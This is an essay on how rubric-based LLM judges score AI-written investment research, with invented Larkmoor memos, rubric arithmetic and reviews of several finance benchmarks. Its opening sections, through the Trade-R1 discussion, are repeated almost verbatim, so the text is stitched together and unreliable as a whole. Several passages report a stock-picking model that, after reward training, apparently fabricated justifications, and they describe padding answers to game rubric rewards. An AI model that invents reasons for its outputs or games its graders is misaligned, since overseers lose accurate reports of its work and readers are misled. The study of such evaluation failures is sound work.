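# Plausible but uninformative reasoning in financial analysis graded by rubrics and LLM judges

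## How written financial analysis is graded, and what makes it informative

Investment analysis is argument, usually written, about what a company or other asset is worth and what will happen to it. Banks and research firms produce it for investors, and a language model with a search tool can now write a full report on a listed company on request. Developers who want to compare or improve these models have to score the reports. In one common method, experts list what a good report should contain, and another language model checks each report against the list. A report can score very well on this check without changing its readers' forecasts.

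An investment memo's thesis is the claim it argues for, for example that a company's sales will disappoint because a large group of customers is leaving. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou et al., 2026) lists the usual parts of a research report: a description of the company and its industry, a recommendation to buy, hold or sell, the thesis behind that recommendation, financial projections, and risks. Consensus is the average of the forecasts that professional analysts have published by a given date. Investors can look it up, so a memo that repeats it does little more than save them a search. Haque and colleagues, who work at JPMorganChase, hold that good analysis should find something distinct from consensus, because such findings are a main source of investment returns.

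A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, written in advance, for grading an answer. Investment research needs a rubric rather than a single answer key because it has many parts to judge and more than one defensible conclusion, as Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *FinAutoRubric*. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria for each of 600 finance questions, with weights from −10 (a severe error) to +10 (an essential element). One criterion worth the full 10 points is that an answer about a bank's liquidity gives the correct formula for the liquidity ratio. An answer's score is the sum of the weights of all criteria that are true of it, divided by the sum of the positive weights.

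An LLM judge is a language model that grades answers, with or without a rubric. Judges are quite good at the narrow task of deciding whether an answer meets a criterion. Akyürek and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their judge reached 0.60 with human experts, compared with 0.59 between two experts. These figures measure agreement about whether an item is in the answer, so they are little evidence of whether the item was worth including.

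When developers use such a score in training, it becomes a reward, the number that training pushes a model to increase. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes this step as converting a fuzzy preference into a single number. Under the reward defined in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model earns points for meeting desirable criteria and for avoiding undesirable ones. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applied such rewards to questions in medicine and science, with 7 to 20 criteria per question. Much of the evidence on this kind of training comes from those two fields, so applying it to finance is an inference.

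### Two memos on one company

Larkmoor Software is an invented company that sells administrative software to colleges, hospitals and local governments. Consensus puts its revenue for next year at $500m. Here is Memo A, which a real research department would stretch over several pages:

> We initiate on Larkmoor with a hold recommendation. The company has recurring revenue, a sticky customer base and meaningful operating leverage in a large and growing market. We forecast revenue of $500m next year, in line with consensus, supported by continued digital adoption and disciplined execution. Results could be better if customer wins accelerate, new products launch or margins expand, and worse if spending slows, pricing comes under pressure or execution is delayed. Our valuation combines a discounted cash flow model with peer multiples, and both suggest that the shares are close to fair value,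 though small changes in growth or discount rates would affect this conclusion. Key risks include competition, a weaker economy, higher interest rates, cybersecurity incidents, changes in regulation, loss of key staff and the integration of acquisitions. Management has a credible record, but past performance may not continue. We believe Larkmoor is well positioned to create value over the medium term, although near-term volatility cannot be excluded. We would become more positive if growth accelerated sustainably and more cautious if it slowed. Investors should monitor customer retention, margins and the wider economic environment.

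Memo B has four sentences:

> Larkmoor's revenue next year will be $460m, which is $40m below consensus. Consensus includes $120m from community colleges, on the assumption that nearly all of them renew. Procurement records from 90 colleges whose contracts ended this spring show that only 60 renewed, compared with 88 of 92 a year earlier. If the other colleges renew at this spring's rate, a third of the $120m will be missing.

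Memo A has a recommendation, a forecast, two valuation methods (discounted cash flow and a comparison of the share price with those of similar companies), seven risks and a list of things to watch. Memo B has almost none of these, but it gives a number that differs from everyone else's and a reason for it that a reader can check.

### Why graders do not wait for returns

A thesis about a company can take years to play out, so a developer choosing between two versions of a model this month can't wait to see which memo made money. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, groups finance with medicine as fields where graders must look at the reasoning because outcomes are slow or expensive to check. Human experts face the same delay, so using them as graders does not remove what *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) calls the pre-realization evaluation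 problem.

Noise is the bigger obstacle. Suppose a skilled analyst's picks beat the market by an average of 3 percentage points a year, and the standard deviation of a single stock's yearly return relative to the market is about 30 points. The average of *n* independent picks then has a standard error of 30/√*n* points, so she needs 400 picks before her edge equals two standard errors. At ten picks a year, that takes forty years. These figures are hypothetical but not wildly unrealistic. Over a few months, skill is much harder to detect, because the edge shrinks in proportion to time while the noise shrinks only with the square root of time.

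Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-R1*, trained a small language model to pick Chinese stocks from daily news. The reward was the picks' return over the next ten days minus the market's. On test data from July to October 2025, the model's cumulative return rose from 32.6% before training to 37.6% after, but its stated reasons got worse. A judge's score for how well evidence, reasoning and decision fitted together fell from 0.90 to 0.44, and the rate of invented claims rose from 2% to 23%. On US stocks, which the training had not covered, the trained model returned 12.6%, compared with 16.9% for the untrained one. Sun and colleagues interpret these results as a sign that the model had learned which stocks were rising and made up the justifications.

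That reading is plausible, but the test results show that four months is too short to settle much. The untrained model earned more than three much better-known systems (Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) in China but less than all three in the United States. On US stocks, the gap between the trained and untrained models is about as large as the untrained model's variation between runs. I put more weight on the collapse in the reasoning score than on any of the returns, though an LLM judge assigned that score.

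## How written financial analysis is graded, and what makes it informative

Investment analysis is argument, usually written, about what a company or other asset is worth and what will happen to it. Banks and research firms produce it for investors, and language models with search tools can now write a full report on a listed company on request. To compare or improve these models, developers have to score their reports. Often, experts list what a good report should contain, and another language model checks each report against the list. A report can score very well on this check without changing its readers' forecasts.

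An investment memo's thesis is the claim it argues for, such as a prediction that a company's sales will disappoint because a large group of customers is leaving. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual parts of a research report: a description of the company and its industry, a recommendation to buy, hold or sell, the thesis behind that recommendation, financial projections, and risks. Consensus is the average forecast that professional analysts have published by a given date. Investors can look it up, so a memo that repeats it does little more than save them a search. Haque and colleagues, who work at JPMorganChase, say good analysis should find something distinct from consensus, because that is a key source of investment returns.

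A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, written in advance, for grading an answer. Investment research needs a rubric rather than a single answer key because it has many parts to judge and more than one defensible analysis (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026, *FinAutoRubric*). For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), finance professionals wrote 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria for each of 600 finance questions, with weights from −10 for a severe error to +10 for an essential element. For example, an answer about a bank's liquidity earns 10 points for giving the correct formula for the liquidity ratio. The score is the sum of the weights of all criteria that are true of the answer, divided by the sum of the positive weights.

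An LLM judge is a language model that grades answers, with or without a rubric. Judges are quite good at deciding whether a criterion holds. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, Akyürek and colleagues found that their chosen judge scored 0.60 with human experts, while two experts scored 0.59 with each other. These scores measure agreement on whether an item is in the answer, but not whether the item was worth including.

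When developers use such a score in training, it becomes a reward, the number that training pushes a model to increase. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes this as converting a fuzzy preference into a single number. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a version in which a model earns points for meeting desirable criteria and for avoiding undesirable ones. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applied the idea to medicine and science, with 7 to 20 criteria per question. Much of the evidence on this kind of training comes from those two fields, so applying it to finance is an inference.

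### Two memos on one company

Larkmoor Software is an invented company that sells administrative software to colleges, hospitals and local governments. Consensus puts its revenue for next year at $500m. Here is Memo A, which a real research department would stretch over several pages:

> We initiate on Larkmoor with a hold recommendation. The company operates in a large and growing market, with recurring revenue, a sticky customer base and meaningful operating leverage. We forecast revenue of $500m next year, in line with consensus, on continued digital adoption and disciplined execution. Upside could come from faster customer wins, new products or margin expansion; downside could come from slower spending, pricing pressure or delays in execution. Our discounted cash flow model and peer multiples both suggest that the shares are close to fair value, though small changes in growth or discount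 rates would affect this conclusion. Key risks include competition, a weaker economy, higher interest rates, cybersecurity incidents, regulatory changes, loss of key staff and the integration of acquisitions. Management has a credible record, but past performance may not continue. Over the medium term, we believe Larkmoor is well positioned to create value, although near-term volatility remains possible. We would become more positive if growth accelerated sustainably and more cautious if it slowed. Investors should monitor customer retention, margins and the wider economy.

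Memo B has four sentences:

> Larkmoor's revenue next year will be $460m, which is $40m below consensus. Consensus includes $120m from community colleges, on the assumption that nearly all of them renew. Procurement records from 90 colleges whose contracts ended this spring show that only 60 renewed, against 88 of 92 a year earlier. If the rest renew at the new rate, a third of the $120m will be missing.

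Memo A has a recommendation, a forecast, seven risks, a list of things to watch and two valuation methods. One method adds up future cash, discounted for the time until it arrives, and the other compares the share price with those of similar companies. Memo B has almost none of these, but it gives a number that differs from everyone else's and a reason that a reader can check.

### Why graders do not wait for returns

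A thesis about a company can take years to prove right or wrong, so a developer choosing between two versions of a model this month can't replace the rubric with a check of which memo made money. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups finance with medicine as a field where graders must look at the reasoning because outcomes are slow or expensive to check. Human experts face the same delay, so using them as graders does not solve what Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *ValueBlindBench*, call the pre-realization evaluation problem.

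Noise is the bigger obstacle. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst's picks beat the market by 3 percentage points a year on average, and that the difference between a single stock's yearly return and the market's has a standard deviation of about 30 points. The average of *n* independent picts then has a standard error of 30/√*n* points, so her edge reaches two standard errors only when *n* is 400. At ten picks a year, that takes forty years. Her edge is even harder to detect over a few months, because it shrinks in proportion to time while the noise shrinks only with the square root of time.

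Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-R1*, trained a small language model to pick Chinese stocks from daily news, with its reward set to the picks' return over the next ten days minus the market's. On test data from July to October 2025, the trained model's cumulative return was 37.6%, against 32.6% for the same model without the training. But a judge's score for how well its evidence, reasoning and decisions fitted together fell from 0.90 to 0.44, and its hallucination rate rose from 2% to 23%. On US stocks, which the training had not covered, the trained model returned 12.6% and the untrained one 16.9%. Sun and colleagues interpret these results as showing that the model had learned to pick stocks with momentum and made up the justifications.

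That reading is plausible, but four months of returns can't settle much. The untrained model earned more than three better-known systems (Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) in China but less than all three in the United States. The US gap between the trained and untrained models is about as large as the amount the untrained model's results vary from run to run. The collapse in the reasoning score probably deserves more weight than any of the returns, though it too comes from an LLM judge.

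Some graders use outcomes as well as a rubric. *Herculean* (2026) tracks the portfolios that a model's ratings produce, but grades the reports separately because portfolio results do not directly measure their quality. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) scores both reasoning and profit. In *Investor's Last Exam* (2026), one rubric compares a revenue forecast for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, with its later reported sales. The Larkmoor memos forecast revenue because it is an easier target than a share price. Companies report revenue on a known date, and it does not fluctuate with the market.

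Grading the text before the outcome is known can introduce an error that grading more memos won't remove. A rubric that gives points for the wrong things does so on every memo, whereas the effect of luck on outcomes averages out over enough memos.

### Added information

For a forecast, the natural test is whether a reader who already knows the public facts can predict better after reading the memo. Let *Y* be the outcome, here Larkmoor's revenue next year. Let *C* be consensus together with a stated set of other public data, such as company filings and share prices, and let *M* be the memo. The memo is informative about *Y* if the best forecast from *C* and *M* has a lower expected error than the best forecast from *C* alone. The size of the improvement is the memo's added information. With squared error as the measure, it is

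$$A = \min_f \, \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(C))^2\big] \; - \; \min_g \, \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - g(C, M))^2\big]$$

where *f* and *g* stand for any rule that turns what the reader knows into a forecast. The rule with the lowest expected squared error is the conditional average, so the expression simplifies to

$$A = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid C, M] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid C]\big)^2\Big]$$

This is the average squared amount by which the memo changes the best forecast, so a memo that never changes the forecast adds nothing to it, however much the memo contains.

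Suppose the best forecast for Larkmoor without any memo is $500m, with a typical error of $40m. Memo A gives no reason to change it. Suppose also that when Memo B's writer has departed from consensus by $40m in the past, the outcome has departed by $20m in the same direction on average. Memo B then lowers the best forecast to $480m. If her memos always move the best forecast by $20m in one direction or the other, the expected squared error falls from 1,600 to 1,200 (in millions of dollars, squared), and the typical error falls from $40m to about $35m.

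Memo B's own figure is no more accurate than consensus, since $460m and $500m are both $20m from the best forecast, but a reader does better with both figures than with either alone. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) comes close to measuring added information when it compares a model's earnings forecasts with analysts' earlier forecasts and with the earnings companies reported. But that comparison shows which forecast was closer, and a model's forecast could be less accurate than the analysts' and still add information.

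The definition uses an average, so it describes a writer or a system over many memos, and a single memo can be lucky. In tests by Haque and colleagues, one professional firm's revenue forecasts missed by 10.6% on average, and those of four AI research agents missed by 19% to 25%. Memo B departs from consensus by only 8%, so one year's result would be weak evidence about its writer. The definition also depends on what *C* includes. The procurement records behind Memo B are public, so if *C* included every public document, a perfect forecaster would already have used them. A grader therefore has to state what information an ordinary informed reader had, and on what date. Finally, the definition rules out a negative *A* only by assuming that the reader knows the writer's record and discounts the memo accordingly. A reader who takes a bad memo at face value can easily end up with a worse forecast.

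### False, generic or already known

Graders catch some kinds of useless text much more easily than others, and false text is the easiest to catch. If Memo A had described Larkmoor as free of debt when it owes $200m, anyone with the accounts could catch the error. Benchmarks do test for false text, and with good reason. Haque and colleagues checked the claims in AI-written reports and found that 53% to 86% were supported by the sources cited, depending on the system.

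Most of Memo A, by contrast, is boilerplate, meaning wording that would fit most companies unchanged. Larkmoor does face competition, and a weaker economy would hurt it, so fact-checking would not catch the problem. Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with rubric criteria in *FinResearchBench II*. They had language models write criteria from ten systems' reports on each of 104 financial questions, and kept the ones that three judges applied unanimously. Of these, 1,087 failed to distinguish between the systems, in 1,056 cases because every report met the criterion. Some of these criteria may well describe things that belong in any decent report, but they can't be used to tell which report is better.

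The $500m figure is specific to Larkmoor and accurately states what analysts expect, so it passes both a fact check and the test of swapping the name. But it was already in print before Memo A was written. Detecting this requires a dated record of what readers already knew. Lee and colleagues' rubrics include an information cutoff, the last date whose information an answer may use. The cutoff keeps later facts out of the grading, but it does not test whether an answer goes beyond what was common knowledge by then.

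*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring informativeness. For each announced merger, GPT-5 listed non-obvious risks and deal-specific facts that a researcher could have found at about the time of the announcement, then graded reports on how many of them they covered. Writing like Memo A should score poorly on this measure. But GPT-5 decides what counts as non-obvious, and a fact can be obscure, specific and true without having any bearing on whether the deal closes. The only way to tell whether it has a bearing is to check its effect on the forecast.

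### When a memo does not have to add anything

Much financial writing serves other purposes. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) describes institutions that use language models to summarize documents, answer questions from customers and analysts, extract information for lending and support compliance reviews. A summary should not go beyond its source, and a disclosure rule may require a list of familiar risks. A reader new to Larkmoor could learn something even from Memo A's thin account of how the company earns its money.

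Several finance benchmarks deliberately avoid questions that call for forecasts. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) left out questions about future events, partly so that its 11,543 criteria would stay valid even if a model saw later web pages. Of those criteria, 74% check the extraction of facts. *BigFinanceBench* (2026) included a question only if experts could agree on a fixed answer at a given date. A high score on either benchmark is good evidence that a system can find and assemble financial facts, but hardly any evidence that its forecasts are useful.

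Lee and colleagues build this distinction into their rubric. When a sourced fact or a calculation settles the answer, the rubric lists the expected value. When more than one well-supported conclusion could be right, it splits the points between the thesis and the evidence and reasoning behind it. A lack of added information is a fault only when the grader means to score judgment. Memo A should be scored on judgment because it ends with a recommendation and a revenue forecast, and readers who pay for either want the analyst's judgment.

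## How a rubric gives points for mentioning things

The usual rubric reward is a weighted share of points. The grader adds the weights of the positive criteria that an answer meets to the weights of the negative criteria whose faults it avoids, then divides by the total weight of all criteria, ignoring minus signs:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{i \in P} w_i\, m_i \; + \; \sum_{j \in N} |w_j|\,(1 - m_j)}{\sum_{i \in P} w_i \; + \; \sum_{j \in N} |w_j|}$$

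Here *P* is the set of criteria with positive weights and *N* is the set with negative weights. *m* is 1 if the LLM judge decides that a criterion is true of the answer, and 0 if not. PRBench's headline score divides by the positive weights only, but Akyürek and colleagues also use the version above when they compare categories of criteria. The two versions rank answers to any single question in the same order. However, a blank answer gets zero on the headline score but gets every point for avoiding faults under the formula above.

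An answer meets a presence criterion by containing something, such as a named risk or a valuation method. It meets an absence criterion by avoiding something, such as a false claim or irrelevant material. Because the formula is a sum, each criterion counts on its own. A sentence about regulation earns the regulation points even if regulation has nothing to do with the thesis. An extra sentence can lower the score only if it contains a fault the rubric already lists, so a writer who is unsure whether a point matters scores best by including it.

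Experts can write presence criteria quickly because reports on most companies have the same parts. Listing the ways a report can be uninformative is much harder. A report can contain boilerplate, restated consensus, three pages of industry history, or a correct calculation that has no bearing on the conclusion. The expert would need a criterion for each of these, and would have to think of them before seeing the answer.

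The rules for writing good criteria also favor giving points for mentions. Akyürek and colleagues require each criterion to test one thing, to be something most readers would agree on, and to contain all the information needed to check it. "Names competition as a risk" easily meets these requirements, but "Tells an informed reader nothing new" does not, because readers would disagree about it and a judge would need to know what was already public. An expert who follows the rules will therefore tend to leave out the one criterion that Memo A would fail. Even the negative criteria in PRBench describe something in the answer. For example, one penalizes discussing a particular section of the US tax code where it is irrelevant, which is a single mistake that the expert foresaw.

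### Scoring the two Larkmoor memos

Suppose an expert writes a rubric for reports on Larkmoor with ten criteria worth 20 points in total. Memo B has no recommendation or valuation and would earn only 4 points. To make the comparison closer, suppose its writer adds one sentence: "Sell: at the multiple of sales that similar companies trade on, the business is worth 8% less than consensus revenue implies."

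| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a recommendation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Uses a valuation method | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Names competition as a risk | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Names a macroeconomic risk | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Names a regulatory risk | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Names an execution risk | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| States that the outlook is uncertain | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Discusses revenue growth | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives a bull case and a bear case (how results could beat or miss the forecast) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
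| Contains no factual error | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **20** | **20** | **9** |

Memo A gets full marks and Memo B gets 45%. The judge applied the rubric correctly, because Memo A does name competition, a weaker economy and regulatory changes, so a more accurate judge would give the same scores.

The obvious fix is to add a criterion for what Memo B does well, such as "gives a dated forecast that departs from consensus, with a reason". If it has weight *w* and only Memo B meets it, Memo A scores 20/(20 + *w*) and Memo B scores (9 + *w*)/(20 + *w*). Memo B wins only if *w* is more than 11, which is over a third of the new total. PRBench's scale stops at 10, and at that weight Memo A still wins by 20 points to 19. The other weights in the table run from 1 to 3, which is "slightly important" on PRBench's scale. So an expert could rate the thesis as critical and everything else as only slightly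 important, and Memo A would still score higher.

PRBench's rules would require splitting the new criterion into parts, but Memo A also gives a forecast for a stated year, so it would earn the points for those parts. Only the departure from consensus and the reason for it separate the memos, and those two parts would still need to be worth more than 11 points combined.

Both writers can also adapt to the scoring. Memo B's writer can gain the missing 11 points by adding a paragraph of standard risks with a line each on upside and downside. Both memos then score 20/20 on the original rubric, though Memo B is longer and no more useful than before. Memo A's writer can meet the new criterion by changing the forecast to $490m and citing "softer renewals", because the criterion requires a reason but doesn't test its quality. A developer could cap the score of any memo without a thesis, but would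 still need a way to tell a real thesis from a reason like "softer renewals".

### What real finance rubrics ask for

The Larkmoor rubric is cruder than those used in serious benchmarks. PRBench has 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria across finance and law, including 10,264 criteria for finance. The experts who wrote the finance criteria had a master's degree, a CFA charter (an investment qualification) or at least six years' experience. They assigned each criterion one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then a weight within that level's range. A second expert reviewed and edited the work, and software checked that the criteria followed the rules. Independent experts then judged whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant, and agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. A criterion can be all of these and still be easy to meet with generic text.

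In one sample task, the user asks which early warnings a bank should set and what steps it should take to keep its liquidity ratio above the legal minimum during a market shock. The rubric's 17 criteria, worth 124 points in total, are all presence criteria. An answer earns 10 points if it "provides at least 3 numerical early warning triggers", 7 if it states five assumptions from a list of seven, and 7 more if it "assigns duties of each step to one of these roles", such as the treasury desk or the risk team. The first criterion requires numbers but does not test whether the triggers are good ones, and a writer could meet the other two using a treasury manual, without engaging with the question. Filler would be unlikely to meet another 7-point criterion, which requires the answer to say whether each step raises the bank's liquid assets or reduces its expected outflows, because the writer has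 to work out what each step does.

In fairness to PRBench, the user named no bank, so the question calls for roughly what the rubric rewards, a well-organized general answer. Fluent text doesn't earn most of the points either. The best of 20 models scored 0.51 on the finance tasks and 0.39 on the harder half of them. The rubric looks like a reasonable test of whether a model knows how bank treasuries work. An investment thesis needs a different test, and none of PRBench's seven categories of finance criteria obviously provides it. The category for handling uncertainty does credit "presenting alternative scenarios", but Memo A does that in a single sentence.

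FinReasoning, a benchmark for Chinese research reports, is meant to grade insight directly. In *From Comprehension to Reasoning*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe its Deep Insight track, which has 1,200 open questions, each based on paragraphs from an industry report. The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote the questions and the reference answers, which follow a template with a framing sentence, a chain from an event through a mechanism to a final impact, and at least one counterpoint, such as an execution risk. Human reviewers checked that the evidence supported these answers. DeepSeek-V3 then graded other models' answers on twelve indicators designed by experts.

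Some of the indicators would lower Memo A's score, especially factual density and computational rigor. It would do well on "balance of arguments", and "logical hierarchy" depends largely on layout. A generic causal chain can also meet the indicator for completeness. For example, a weaker economy reduces customers' budgets, so they delay purchases and revenue growth slows. This chain has every step in the template, but it fits nearly every company that sells to businesses.

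Four models scored between 95.7 and 96.3 out of 100 on the causal dimension of the rubric, so it barely separates them. The 19 models averaged 72.5 on Deep Insight overall, compared with 44.8 on finding and correcting errors in financial text and 62.1 on working with a database. Zhu and colleagues conclude that error correction and data work are the main bottlenecks. The insight rubric may also be easier to satisfy than real insight is to produce, but the averages can't show whether it is, because the three tracks use different scoring methods. Two financial experts reviewed half of the samples that the LLM judge had graded on this track and the error-correction track, and agreed with the judge on 83.7% of them. That supports how the judge applies the rubric, but the scoring doesn't compare the models' analysis with what later happened in the industry.

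### When every criterion is a specific fact

Samaya, a company that sells AI agents to investors, built FrontierFinance with much narrower criteria, so an answer in Memo A's style would earn very little. Its 220 questions have an average of 52 equally weighted criteria each, and three LLM judges vote on whether an answer meets each one. The score is the share of criteria met, averaged over the questions. On a question about Intel's slowdown, one criterion requires the answer to state that revenue was $54.20 billion in 2023, and the judges are instructed to reject a different figure given to the same precision.

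Some criteria are still so generic that a writer could meet them by copying a company's publicity. One question asks which medical device companies would gain or lose from new US tariffs, and an answer gets a point for saying that Becton Dickinson makes "a wide range of medical devices, instrument systems, and reagents". Another asks how the AI strategies of Alphabet and Microsoft have diverged, and one of its essential items is that Alphabet regards AI as "a profound platform shift central to its mission".

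Models meet the looser criteria more often. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 with only a web search tool met 57% of the criteria about format, 42% of those about analysis and 17% of those about facts. Part of the gap probably comes from the tool, since web search is a poor way to get figures from company filings. But Samaya's *frontier finance*, the post that launched the benchmark, reports that systems in general do best on format.

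On the benchmark's website, Zhang and colleagues promise to reward "completeness and precision rather than surface-level keyword matching". The criteria require precise figures, but the formula doesn't deduct points for wrong or irrelevant text, so an answer that meets 30 criteria gets the same score with or without ten false claims. Zhang and colleagues found no clear relation between length and score among nine models, though such a formula might be expected to favor longer answers. Most of the models wrote answers of fairly similar length.

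Memo B would also do badly on this kind of test, unless the expert who wrote the list happened to include college renewal rates. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. On questions such as which companies to look at, an answer that overlaps with the rubric may outscore one that is equally correct but framed differently. They expect the effect to average out over many questions, and it should, to the extent that it comes from the quirks of individual experts. But averaging does not correct for the fact that every list gives credit only for what somebody had already thought of.

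### The audit of FrontierFinance

In August 2026, the Substack newsletter theagenticanalyst published an audit of FrontierFinance's answer keys, the lists of criteria for each question. The auditor, a former hedge fund analyst and self-declared competitor of Samaya, read all 220 keys by hand, made further passes with language models, and judged 163 (74%) defective. The auditor believes that a correct answer would fail under 75 of those defective keys.

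One question about Norwegian Cruise Line has 199 criteria, and 191 of them reproduce one analyst's debt model cell by cell, including its arbitrary assumptions. A careful analyst who made different assumptions could lose 96% of the points. Answer keys like this one also pull answers toward the key writer's view. Other keys don't match their questions. One question asks for Molson Coors' sales volumes, which the company publishes, but 52 of the 53 essential data items in the key are about net sales. Another asks for the top ten quantum computing companies without defining "top", and the key requires a particular list that leaves out IonQ. Two nearly identical questions about how the payments company Marqeta makes money have 8 and 44 criteria, and the same system scored twelve points higher on one than on the other.

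The 74% figure may make the problem seem worse than it is, because the auditor counted keys with at least one error, not individual wrong criteria. If each criterion had a 2.5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 74% of keys with 52 criteria would contain an error. Real errors cluster, as the debt model shows, so this is only an illustration. The 75 keys that would fail a correct answer are a more serious problem.

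Because a competitor has a motive to find fault, the auditor ran a blind check. It mixed 73 of the flagged keys with 20 it considered sound and did not label which were which. For each key, one AI agent argued that it was defective, a second defended it, and a third ruled on whether a correct answer to the question as written would fail. The auditor ran the procedure twice, once with GPT 5.6 Sol and once with Claude Opus 5.

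| | GPT 5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a problem, of 73 flagged keys | 67 | 73 | 67 |
| Found a problem, of 20 control keys | – | – | 5 |
| Said a correct answer would fail, of 73 flagged keys | 54 | 29 | 26 |
| Repeated its decision when rerun, of 20 cases | 11 | 19 | – |

The gap between 92% of the flagged keys and 25% of the controls is good evidence that the auditor was not marking keys at random, but weaker evidence that the total is right. The check covered fewer than half of the 163 keys, and the number suggests that these were mostly the ones the auditor considered worst. Language models had also helped with the original audit, so their agreement with it is not fully independent. Both models found problems in five control keys, which could mean that the auditor missed some defects or that an agent told to argue that a key is defective will usually find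 something wrong.

The models disagree widely on how serious the defects are. GPT 5.6 Sol repeated its decision in only 11 of 20 reruns, about what chance would produce on a yes-or-no question, so its count of 54 deserves little weight. A third model, used as an arbiter, judged 39 of 72 keys materially defective. A cautious estimate is that a correct answer would fail on at least the 26 keys where both models reached that conclusion, or 12% of the benchmark. The auditor's own count of 75 would raise that share to 34%. Even 12% is high for a test that ranks products, though no human expert without a stake in the result has checked it.

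Another of the auditor's arguments is weaker. All eleven published systems score worse in the categories with more defective keys, and the correlation for Samaya's own system is −0.96. But there are only six categories, and open-ended questions are plausibly harder both to answer and to write keys for, which would produce the same pattern even if the defects had no effect on scores.

The auditor also objects to ranking systems by a single run. Samaya's launch post gave its own system 50.8% and Claude Fable 5 49.2%, a lead of 1.6 points. When the auditor reran the same questions under the same setup, about ten verdicts changed. Zhang and colleagues report 52.9% for Samaya's system, or 56.0% for a high-effort version, against the same 49.2%, so the lead is now larger but still has no error bars. The auditor also says that the public test software gives every model March 2026 as the current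 date, even for questions from 2024, while Zhang and colleagues say they gave each system the question's own date. On either account, a model with live web search could read about events that came after the question.

Samaya does not appear to have replied to the audit. It could fix the wrong figures and dates by correcting the keys. The Norwegian Cruise Line key is harder to fix, because its 191 items may all be accurate copies of the analyst's model. To give a different model fair credit, the rubric would need criteria about whether the assumptions are sound, but Samaya's experts removed subjective criteria of that kind when they cleaned up the lists.

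## Risk lists and hedges that no outcome can contradict

Memo A beat Memo B by 11 points, all from criteria about risk and uncertainty, and no outcome can prove the text that earned them wrong. If Larkmoor has a bad year, one of the seven listed risks will probably cover the reason. A good year wouldn't contradict the memo either, because the writer only warned of what might happen.

A warning is much more useful with a likelihood, a size, a date and a trigger, meaning the first sign that a reader should look for. For Larkmoor it might read:

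> There is a 40% chance that Larkmoor loses a third of its community colleges by June, which would cut next year's revenue by $40m. The losses would appear first in April's procurement records.

A reader can act on this now and check it in June. But under a criterion such as "names the loss of customers as a risk", it earns the same points as the phrase "loss of customers" alone.

The difference between the two can be measured in bits of surprise. If a reader gave probability *p* to what happened, the standard measure of surprise is log₂(1/*p*) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. Suppose Memo A's writer extends the list to twelve risks, including lost renewals, and one of the twelve will cause most of the damage next year. Because the list is unranked, a reader with no other information gives each risk a probability of 1/12, and the surprise is log₂(12) = 3.58 bits whichever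 risk it is. If the writer had put 40% on the right risk, the surprise would have been log₂(1/0.4) = 1.32 bits.

The 2.26-bit reduction in surprise is the best case, because the writer might pick the wrong risk. With 40% on one risk and the other 60% spread evenly over the remaining eleven, a wrong pick leaves 4.20 bits of surprise, which is worse than no ranking at all. The ranking reduces surprise on average only if the favored risk is the main one more than about 21% of the time. If it is the main one 40% of the time, as claimed, the average reduction is 0.54 bits. Ranking risks can therefore count against the writer, which gives readers good reason to want it and writers good reason to avoid it.

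Real readers already know that software companies lose customers more often than they lose buildings to earthquakes, so they don't start from 1/12, and their surprise is below 3.58 bits before they read the list. An unranked list doesn't reduce it. A longer list may even do harm. A reader who treated 24 listed risks as equally likely would face 4.58 bits of surprise, one bit more than with twelve, yet a rubric with a criterion for each risk would give the longer list more points.

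### Risk sections in company filings

Researchers have measured what investors learn from the lists of risks that American companies publish. Since 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, has required listed companies to include a section on risk factors in their annual report, the 10-K. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2013) explains that companies don't have to estimate how likely a risk is or how much it would cost. Critics therefore expected them to list every possible risk. The gunmaker Remington Arms did much as the critics expected in its 2009 filing, warning of economic downturns, weather and "other Acts of God", and then of "additional risks and uncertainties not currently known to us", which covers any risk not on the list.

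The critics were only partly right. Campbell and colleagues counted risk-related words in these sections and found that riskier companies wrote more, and that companies exposed to a particular type of risk gave more of the section to it. They then isolated the part of each disclosure that investors would not have expected. A larger unexpected part was associated with more volatile shares afterwards, shares that moved more closely with the market, and a lower share price in the days around the filing. It was also associated with a narrower gap between buying and selling prices, a sign that some investors no longer knew much more than others. Their model of what investors expected explained about 80% of the variation in the disclosures, so investors could probably have predicted most of the differences between companies.

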